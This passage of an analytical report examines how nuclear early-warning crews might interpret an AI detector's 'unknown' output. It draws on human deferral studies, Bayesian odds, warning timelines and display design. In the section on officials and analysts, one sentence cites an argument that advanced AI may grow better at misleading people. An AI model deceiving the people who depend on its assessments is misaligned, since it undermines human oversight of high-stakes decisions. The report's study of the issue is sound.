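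Most of the events that a detector passes to a warning crew would be harmless. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of such an imbalance. They showed 226 people 150 pictures of galaxies that a model had deferred and asked them to classify each one as smooth or not smooth. Depending on the group, 10%, 50% or 90% of the galaxies were smooth. Participants did not know the proportion and received no feedback.

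People did worse on whichever kind of galaxy was common. They correctly classified 79% of smooth galaxies when these were rare, 72% when half the galaxies were smooth, and 62% when nearly all were. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row, as students do after answering "B" to several exam questions in a row. An exploratory analysis fits this explanation. In the two groups with uneven mixes, people who changed their answer after a long run of identical ones were more likely to be wrong.

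Researchers usually find the opposite when people search for something rare. Pesenti and colleagues review studies in which people missed more targets when 10% or fewer of the images contained one. This "prevalence effect" appears in laboratory tests, in simulations with trained airport screeners and in real breast-cancer screening.

The prevalence effect seems the greater danger for a warning crew. The galaxy participants had no reason to expect a lopsided mix, but a crew learns from experience that nearly all its alerts are harmless and wouldn't be surprised by another harmless one. Pesenti and colleagues imagine an airport screener who receives only scans of harmless pointed objects, learns to dismiss them quickly, and then dismisses a dangerous one.

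They also found that deferral systems tend to defer a large share of rare cases. They trained models on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. When the systems deferred roughly 10% of all scans, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the scans with a collapsed lung. If collapsed lungs were as common in the test scans as in the training scans, only about one in seven deferred scans would have shown one. For an event as rare as a new missile, the share would be far smaller.

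### Judging ships and aircraft

In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to military surveillance. Thirty-five people, mostly students, watched a simulated map with 30 vessels for 12 minutes at a time. They counted how many of each vessel's seven features looked suspicious, then classified it as friendly (up to two), uncertain (three or four) or suspect (five or more). The features changed twice during each session. Participants had no AI help, because the researchers wanted a baseline for testing a decision aid later.

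When participants made mistakes, they tended to choose a less threatening category. They recognised at least 95% of friendly vessels in every session, but only 60% to 75% of suspect ones. When they called a vessel suspect, they were right at least 89% of the time. The researchers see this as a cautious strategy that avoids exaggerating threats. But some errors might be old labels that participants hadn't updated after a vessel's features changed.

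"Uncertain" had an exact definition in this task, so a vessel with four suspicious features belonged in that category as clearly as one with none belonged in "friendly". An "unknown" missile track is different because nobody knows what it is. Still, the students and the clinicians both tended to err towards doing less. Warning staff have reasons to do more, such as the instruction to give regional commanders a "worst case". It is unclear whether these reasons would offset the tendency.

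Other research suggests that people can use imperfect automation sensibly when they can still check the underlying data. *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* describes a display that dimmed the symbols of aircraft it rated as less threatening. Its 27 participants distrusted the ratings enough to spot-check them, and dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they judged to be serious threats. The timeliness of their responses to threatening aircraft improved by 25%. Because the dimmed aircraft stayed on the screen, the software's mistakes remained visible, as they would not if a filter deleted tracks. McCarley, Knight and Fletcher (2024), in *Decision support improves information integration and criterion placement*, found that a decision aid helped people combine several clues about a military contact and take account of how common each kind of contact was.

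### How far the results apply to a warning crew

The main difficulty in applying these results is that none of the abstentions indicated a new kind of input. The wildlife model deferred when its score was doubtful, Jabbour and colleagues withheld scores that they mostly knew to be wrong, and Wolczynski and colleagues withheld advice at random. In every study, the correct answer was also one of the options on the screen, which would not be true for a crew trying to name a new missile.

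The standard for a good response also differs. When a system abstains because an event is ambiguous, a reasonable standard is that people do at least as well as they would without the system. But an "unknown" output contains information about the event, and a crew that acted as if it had no detector would be ignoring it. Experiments on unknown outputs would therefore need to test whether people change their decisions in the right way, for example by continuing to treat the event as a possible missile for longer.

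The clinicians were also under less time pressure. They took about 20 minutes for nine patients, or roughly two minutes each, which is not far from the time a warning crew might have, but they had no deadline and their patients did not get worse while they thought. They also received all the information at once. A crew can wait for more data as a missile climbs, but waiting delays the warning.

The participants worked alone. In a warning centre, colleagues and other command posts can check a report, which should catch many false alarms. They are less likely to catch the kind of error that deferral made more common among the clinicians, because an operator who dismisses an unknown track may never mention it. A team could reduce that risk by showing every unknown output to everyone, though each member might then assume someone else was dealing with it.

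Crews also practise with simulated attacks, while most participants had only a short introduction to the system. Drills could teach operators what "unknown" means and give them the feedback that the galaxy and finance participants lacked. The smaller effect among clinicians who had used such tools before is weak evidence that this would work. But people in a drill expect something to happen, so their performance may be a poor guide to how they would respond on a quiet night shift.

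Extreme rarity is the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment. The system could withhold its score for half of the patients that clinicians treated with AI help, and even the rarest kind of galaxy made up 10% of the pictures in the galaxy study. Participants in that study made 33,900 judgments. If only one event in 1,200 had been real, as in the Space Force's figures for missile tracks, about 28 of those judgments would have involved a real event, and most participants would never have seen one.

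## What an "unknown" should change for a warning crew

No experiment has tested how a crew treats an "unknown" output when nearly every event is harmless. Probability theory can still show how much the output should change the crew's estimate of the chance of an attack, based on how often the output appears in attacks and in harmless events.

### How much evidence an "unknown" carries

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, is simplest when written in odds:

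odds of attack afterwards = odds beforehand × (share of attacks that produce an "unknown" / share of harmless events that produce one)

An "unknown" should make a crew more or less worried about an attack, depending on how often their detector gives that output for attacks and for harmless events. Suppose the odds of an attack are one in a million before the output appears. If the detector outputs "unknown" for 30% of attacks and 1% of harmless events, the output multiplies those odds by 30, to about one in 33,000. If it outputs "unknown" for 2% of attacks and 5% of harmless events, the output multiplies them by 0.4, to one in 2.5 million.

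The starting odds also matter. If a crew in a crisis already puts the chance of an attack at 1%, a ratio of 30 raises it to 23%. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study for the Pentagon by Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), explains that analysts already consider the international situation when they judge whether a warning is false. Podvig (2006) warns in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* that this is only a partial safeguard, because a severe enough accident can change how leaders see the situation.

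A crew also has to compare "unknown" with the labels the detector could have given instead. The rates in this table are invented:

| Output | Share of attacks | Share of harmless events | Ratio | One in a million becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A missile type | 69% | 0.1% | 690 | one in 1,450 |
| Unknown | 30% | 1% | 30 | one in 33,000 |
| Wildfire or another harmless label | 1% | 98.9% | 0.01 | one in 99 million |

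At these rates, a crew that treated "unknown" as equivalent to "wildfire" would underestimate the odds of an attack by a factor of about 3,000.

### The rate nobody can measure

Engineers can estimate the share of harmless events that produce an "unknown" from operating logs, at least until the sensors change. They can't do the same for attacks, because there are no recordings of a nuclear missile attack. Test launches of known missiles are not a substitute, since the enemy would choose which missiles to use. The missing rate is

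(share of attacking missiles that are new × share of new missiles flagged) + (share that are familiar × false-unknown rate)

Suppose 60% of the attacking missiles are new, and a detector flags half of the new ones and wrongly flags 1% of the familiar ones. It then outputs "unknown" for 30.4% of the attacking missiles. If the new missiles are modified old ones and the same detector flags only 5% of them, the figure is 3.4%. If every missile is familiar, the same detector outputs "unknown" for 1% of them. If it also does so for 1% of harmless events, an "unknown" then gives the crew no information about whether an event is an attack.

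A new missile type also changes how often harmless events produce unknown outputs. A country usually tests a missile before relying on it, so the first launches are harmless and may produce unknown outputs. Once engineers add the type to the training data, the detector should label it, so a later attack with that missile is less likely to produce an "unknown". If countries prefer to attack with missiles they have already tested, first flights could make unknown outputs more common among harmless launches than among attacks. The ratio of 0.4 is therefore quite plausible once a crew knows that the object is a rocket.

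An unknown output can raise the odds that a doubtful track is a rocket and lower the odds that a confirmed rocket is part of an attack. A crew should therefore judge separately whether a track is a rocket and whether it is part of an attack.

It should also use a range of ratios, not a single number. With ratios from 0.4 to 30, odds of one in a million end up between one in 2.5 million and one in 33,000. Even one in 33,000 is far too low to justify reporting an attack, though it may well justify checking another sensor. In the crisis example, the same ratios give probabilities from 0.4% to 23%, a range too wide to be conclusive. The crew would learn more from the object's flight path.

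### Four rules a crew could follow

A crew could ignore the output and judge the event from the sensor data alone. This is reasonable when the ratio may be close to 1, or when the detector is newly installed and nobody knows how it behaves on live data. But the crew would lose its only automatic warning that the event's true type may be missing from the catalogue. An operator who needs a label would probably pick the known missile that looks most similar, which is the mistake the output is meant to prevent.

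The main danger of a rule that treats every "unknown" as harmless is that a crew would dismiss the first launch of a new missile. The crew would also struggle to notice its errors, because once it drops a track, it stops collecting the data that could prove it wrong. At 1,200 false alarms per real event, the rule would be right almost every time, so a crew could follow it for years without a visible mistake and save a lot of attention. The Vela panel and the clinicians in the deferral study leaned towards inaction even without such a rule.

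Treating an "unknown" as the worst case suits regional warning, where troops can take shelter and lose little if the alarm is false, but it is much riskier in strategic warning. Under a 1977 White House notification chart, available from the National Security Archive, a threat assessment conference immediately becomes a missile attack conference if NORAD's assessment is medium or high. A crew that rated every unidentified rocket as a probable attack could bring the president into the response to a research launch.

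The crew could instead report the launch at once, but hold off on labelling it while they seek a radar track. This works best when the missile will come within range of a radar with plenty of time left. It fails if no radar can detect the object soon enough, or if the crew waits for a radar identification when the missile is missing from the radar's catalogue too.

### The same rocket on two timelines

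In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Marsh (1985) estimated when each step in a warning would happen. The table adds an unknown output to her sequence, with times in minutes after launch.

| Step | Long-range missile | Submarine-launched missile |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite data produce a first quick report | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A fuller report gives launch point and direction; the detector outputs "unknown" | 2 | 2 |
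| The system rates the event as a threat or no threat | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Radar confirms the missile | 5.5 to 9.5 | 5.5 to 9.5 |
| NORAD's commander gives an assessment | 6 to 10 | 6 to 10 |
| Last chance to order retaliation before impact, if the launch takes 3 minutes | 27 | 9 |
| Impact | 30 | 12 |

For the long-range missile, every rule leaves time to correct a mistake. A crew that ignores the output judges the track at about 2.5 minutes, and the radar provides a check three to seven minutes later. If the crew dismisses the track, the radar detection should prompt them to reconsider, unless a filter has removed the radar track too. Under the worst-case rule, leaders could hear of a possible attack 3.5 to 7.5 minutes before NORAD's assessment, but if the rocket is harmless, they would spend those minutes on a false alarm. If the crew holds the label, leaders have a confirmed track within ten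 minutes and at least 17 minutes left to decide.

The submarine-launched missile leaves far less time. If the radar confirms it at 5.5 minutes, holding the label still gives the president three minutes to decide. If confirmation takes 9.5 minutes, the last chance to order a launch before impact has passed. A crew that dismissed the track might discover its mistake too late, as might one that ignored the output and misjudged the data. The worst-case rule gives leaders as much as 6.5 minutes, but they would have to act on one sensor whose detector could not identify the object. If the launch takes six minutes instead of three, no rule leaves time for a decision after radar confirmation.

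Marsh says elsewhere that a coastal radar should pick up a submarine-launched missile two to five minutes after launch. The later times in her model allow for slower detections, such as when a missile flies an unusually flat trajectory and takes longer to come into the radar's view.

Her 12-minute flight assumes Soviet submarines close to the American coast. According to Podvig, Russia no longer kept submarines there by 2006, and the flight would have taken about 25 minutes. In most of his scenarios, the United States would have confirmation from both kinds of sensor 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. Holding the label would be practical in those conditions, though a submarine could always move closer.

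Russia has less time. Podvig put the flight time of an American submarine-launched missile at 15 minutes or less, and two-sensor confirmation might come only ten minutes before impact. Postol (2024) estimates that radar would give Russian leaders seven or eight minutes' warning of such a missile. A Russian crew that waited for a second sensor could easily use up the time its leaders have to decide.

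Estimates of an American president's decision time also vary widely. Marsh's model leaves 17 to 21 minutes for a long-range attack, partly because it allows only 30 seconds for NORAD's assessment. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reports that analysts expect less than ten minutes. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives the president two or three minutes at best. If Lewis is right, a two-minute argument about an unknown output could take up most of that time.

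The deadlines in the table matter only if leaders want to fire land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. Chambers and colleagues argue that leaders would face little pressure to do this if only a few missiles were under threat, because hundreds more would survive, along with the submarines and bombers. The president can also choose to wait. This is a strong argument for holding the label on a single unidentified rocket. It is weaker if the rocket appears to be heading for Washington, since Chambers and colleagues consider an attack on national leaders the most worrying threat to decision time.

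### When the event is new to both sensors

Infrared and radar sensors detect an object independently, but both may depend on the same incomplete catalogue to identify it, so a second "unknown" may add little to the first.

Suppose an infrared detector and a radar detector both output "unknown", each with a ratio of 30. If the outputs were independent, both among attacks and among harmless events, the crew could multiply the ratios to get 900. A one-in-a-million chance of an attack would then become about one in 1,100.

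But a new rocket on a test flight can produce both outputs. Suppose half of the harmless events that the infrared detector flags are new rockets, and the radar detector flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It would then flag about 45% of these harmless events. If it also flags 90% of the attacking missiles that were new to the infrared detector, the second "unknown" has a ratio of only 2. The combined ratio is then 60, which gives odds of about one in 17,000. The second "unknown" is mostly further evidence that the rocket is new, which doesn't show whether it is dangerous.

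The radar's position and speed measurements are much more useful because they don't depend on the catalogue. A crew requesting a second sensor should therefore ask whether there is an object and where it is going before asking what it is.

When a radar detects nothing, that is also evidence, but only if it should have detected a real missile by then. Suppose the radar would have detected a real missile with 95% probability and would find nothing in 99% of false infrared detections. Finding nothing then lowers the odds of a real missile by a factor of about 20. If the missile would still be below the radar's horizon, finding nothing should not change the odds.

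This timing is harder to judge for a new weapon. Chambers and colleagues single out advanced cruise missiles and fast manoeuvring vehicles as weapons that complicate warning. Both can fly much lower than a ballistic missile, so a radar may detect them later than a crew expects. A crew that uses a familiar missile's flight path to predict when the radar should detect the weapon could dismiss a real attack too early.

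Gaps in coverage cause a similar problem. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000), an analysis of the 1995 Norwegian rocket incident, concludes that Russia's satellites could reliably rule out an attack by American land-based missiles but not one by submarines. According to Podvig (1994), the Soviet Union never completed its radar network, so it could not strictly follow the two-sensor rule. A display should therefore distinguish between "no detection" and "no coverage".

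### What the display should carry

A useful display would first show the launch point, direction, predicted impact area and time left, because the crew can act on these. Below that, it could show why the detector gave no label. For the earlier three-feature example, it might read: "Type not identified. Acceleration 54 m/s², outside the recorded range for every known type. Nearest match: type B. Radar data expected in four minutes."

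An "unknown" can mean an ambiguous event, a novel event or a damaged signal, and each needs a different response. If two known missiles fit equally well, the crew can prepare for both. If none fits, the crew should not assume that the event has the range or payload of a known missile. If the signal is damaged, the crew should check the sensor.

Showing the nearest known class gives operators a starting point but is riskier, because it could mislead them, as the model's wrong guesses did in the wildlife study. As a compromise, the display could show the measured difference first and reveal the nearest class only when an operator asks for it. If the display fills in missing details, such as range, from the nearest class, it should always mark them as guesses.

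A figure such as "30 times more likely to be an attack" would also be misleading, because it depends on a rate nobody can measure. The display could instead show the number of unknown outputs that month and the number that staff have traced to familiar causes. As with the Vela zoo, the ones left unexplained would not necessarily be harmless.

The message also has to make sense when someone reads it aloud. Chambers and colleagues expect leaders in the most urgent situations to get their information by voice or video conference, though the Air Force was developing a visual decision aid in 2019. "Launch confirmed, missile type not identified" is clearer than "unknown", which could mean an unknown missile, an unknown target or a faulty sensor.

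Adding an "unknown" output may also lead crews to trust the detector's ordinary labels too much. If the detector fails to flag half of all novel missiles and has a 1% false-unknown rate, an ordinary label only about halves the odds that a missile is novel. Podvig warned that improving Russia's warning radars and satellites all at once could similarly raise confidence by more than the improvement justified, because operators would have no time to learn from experience. A warning centre could reduce this risk by running the new output beside the existing system for some months before crews rely on it.

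### Deadlines and frequent unknowns

A crew holding a label needs a time limit, or it may keep waiting for information that never comes. One way to set the limit is to work backwards from impact. For the 12-minute flight, subtract three minutes for the launch, two for the president and half a minute for NORAD's assessment. The crew should then pass the event on no later than 6.5 minutes after launch, which is 4.5 minutes after the "unknown" appears. For the 30-minute flight, with ten minutes for the president, the limit is 16.5 minutes after launch. Radar confirmation should normally arrive before the longer deadline but may well come after the shorter one.

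The crew may not know how far a new missile can fly, so it should use the shortest flight time that fits the track. If the launch is still unidentified at the deadline, the crew should report that and list the missing checks. It should not change "unknown" to "attack" or "no threat" just because time has run out. Marsh describes NORAD assessments as having either high or low confidence, and a low-confidence report would suit an unresolved event.

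There is also a precedent for telling leaders about an unexplained launch without calling it an attack. The 1977 White House chart lists a separate call, NUCFLASH, for nuclear incidents, including accidental, unauthorised or "unexplained" missile launches. With a modern equivalent, crews could report an unidentified launch to senior staff without starting the attack procedure.

Any protective steps in the meantime should be reversible. Marsh notes that commanders can recall bombers after take-off but cannot recall land-based missiles. An unknown output might therefore contribute to a decision to move aircraft, but it should not automatically lead to a missile launch. Even recallable steps carry some risk, because an adversary might notice the bombers moving and think an attack is being prepared.

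The number of unknown outputs limits how carefully a crew can examine each one. At five minutes each, the 500 daily false unknowns in the earlier radar example would take nearly 42 hours. A false-unknown rate of 0.1% instead of 5% would cut this to 50 minutes, but the detector would miss more new missiles that resemble old ones. Engineers should choose the cut-off to suit the size of the crew. The crew can then sort the remaining unknowns by flight path and examine objects heading for a defended area before stationary heat sources.

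Unknown outputs may also arrive in bursts when a sensor deteriorates or new software changes the data. Under the 2011 instruction that Hayes analyses, regional warning units must report any change in capability that they expect to last more than two minutes. A warning centre could treat a burst from one sensor as a possible loss of capability, as long as it kept the individual tracks on the screen. An adversary might also provoke unknown outputs to distract or mislead a crew.

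### What officials and analysts have said about AI

Public agreement is strongest on the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that Presidents Xi and Biden agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and proposes extending the agreement to all nuclear-armed states. Neither that agreement nor Strategic Command's assurance that humans will keep making the key decisions specifies what a warning detector should do with an event it can't identify, although the detector's output may influence those decisions.

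Agahi suggests that AI could help earlier in the process by combining satellite, radar and intelligence data faster than people can, and by helping to distinguish launches from false alarms. She also argues that recognising a launch is different from judging a threat, because the software may lack the political and military context. She cites a February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning against relying on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence.

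Others worry that better software will make leaders too confident. Calabria (2026) argues in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit* that advanced AI may make fewer routine errors while becoming better at misleading people. Podvig similarly argued that, even without AI, operators of the American warning system might not question a false warning that looked credible, because the system seemed so reliable. A detector that sometimes outputs "unknown" could help with both problems, but only if crews remain willing to question its other outputs.

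Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026) report in *AI for peace* that an assembly of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders at the Vatican warned in July 2026 that combining AI and nuclear weapons was rapidly eroding human control. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an October article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that keeping people nominally in charge is not enough. They say AI could send leaders more information than they can absorb, and that even accurate information could lead to a bad decision.

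Their evidence includes a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults about a hypothetical war with Iran. One group considered a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 31.6% supported it. Another considered a strike that would kill two million, and 27.6% supported it. When participants later saw both options, support for the larger strike fell to 5.1%, but overall support for a strike rose to 40%, apparently because the smaller one looked better by comparison.

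The experiment shows that people can give different answers when the same facts appear beside different alternatives. Its participants were choosing whether to attack, not interpreting a warning, so it doesn't show how a crew would respond to an "unknown" output. The result is still a good reason to test several displays before choosing one, particularly if the display includes the closest match among known missiles. Slovic and Lin want institutional safeguards that protect leaders from their worst impulses, and a rule against treating an unidentified launch as a confirmed attack would fit that aim.

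None of these analysts appears to discuss whether a warning detector should be able to abstain. Chatham House comes closest by calling the difference between peacetime and crisis data a key challenge, since engineers design out-of-distribution flags to detect such differences. Agahi's proposal to look for unusual sensor readings would also produce a flag, but its purpose is to find faulty equipment. The choice between the four crew rules would therefore fall largely to the commands that write warning procedures. No public American procedure yet covers what a crew should do when a detector outputs "unknown".
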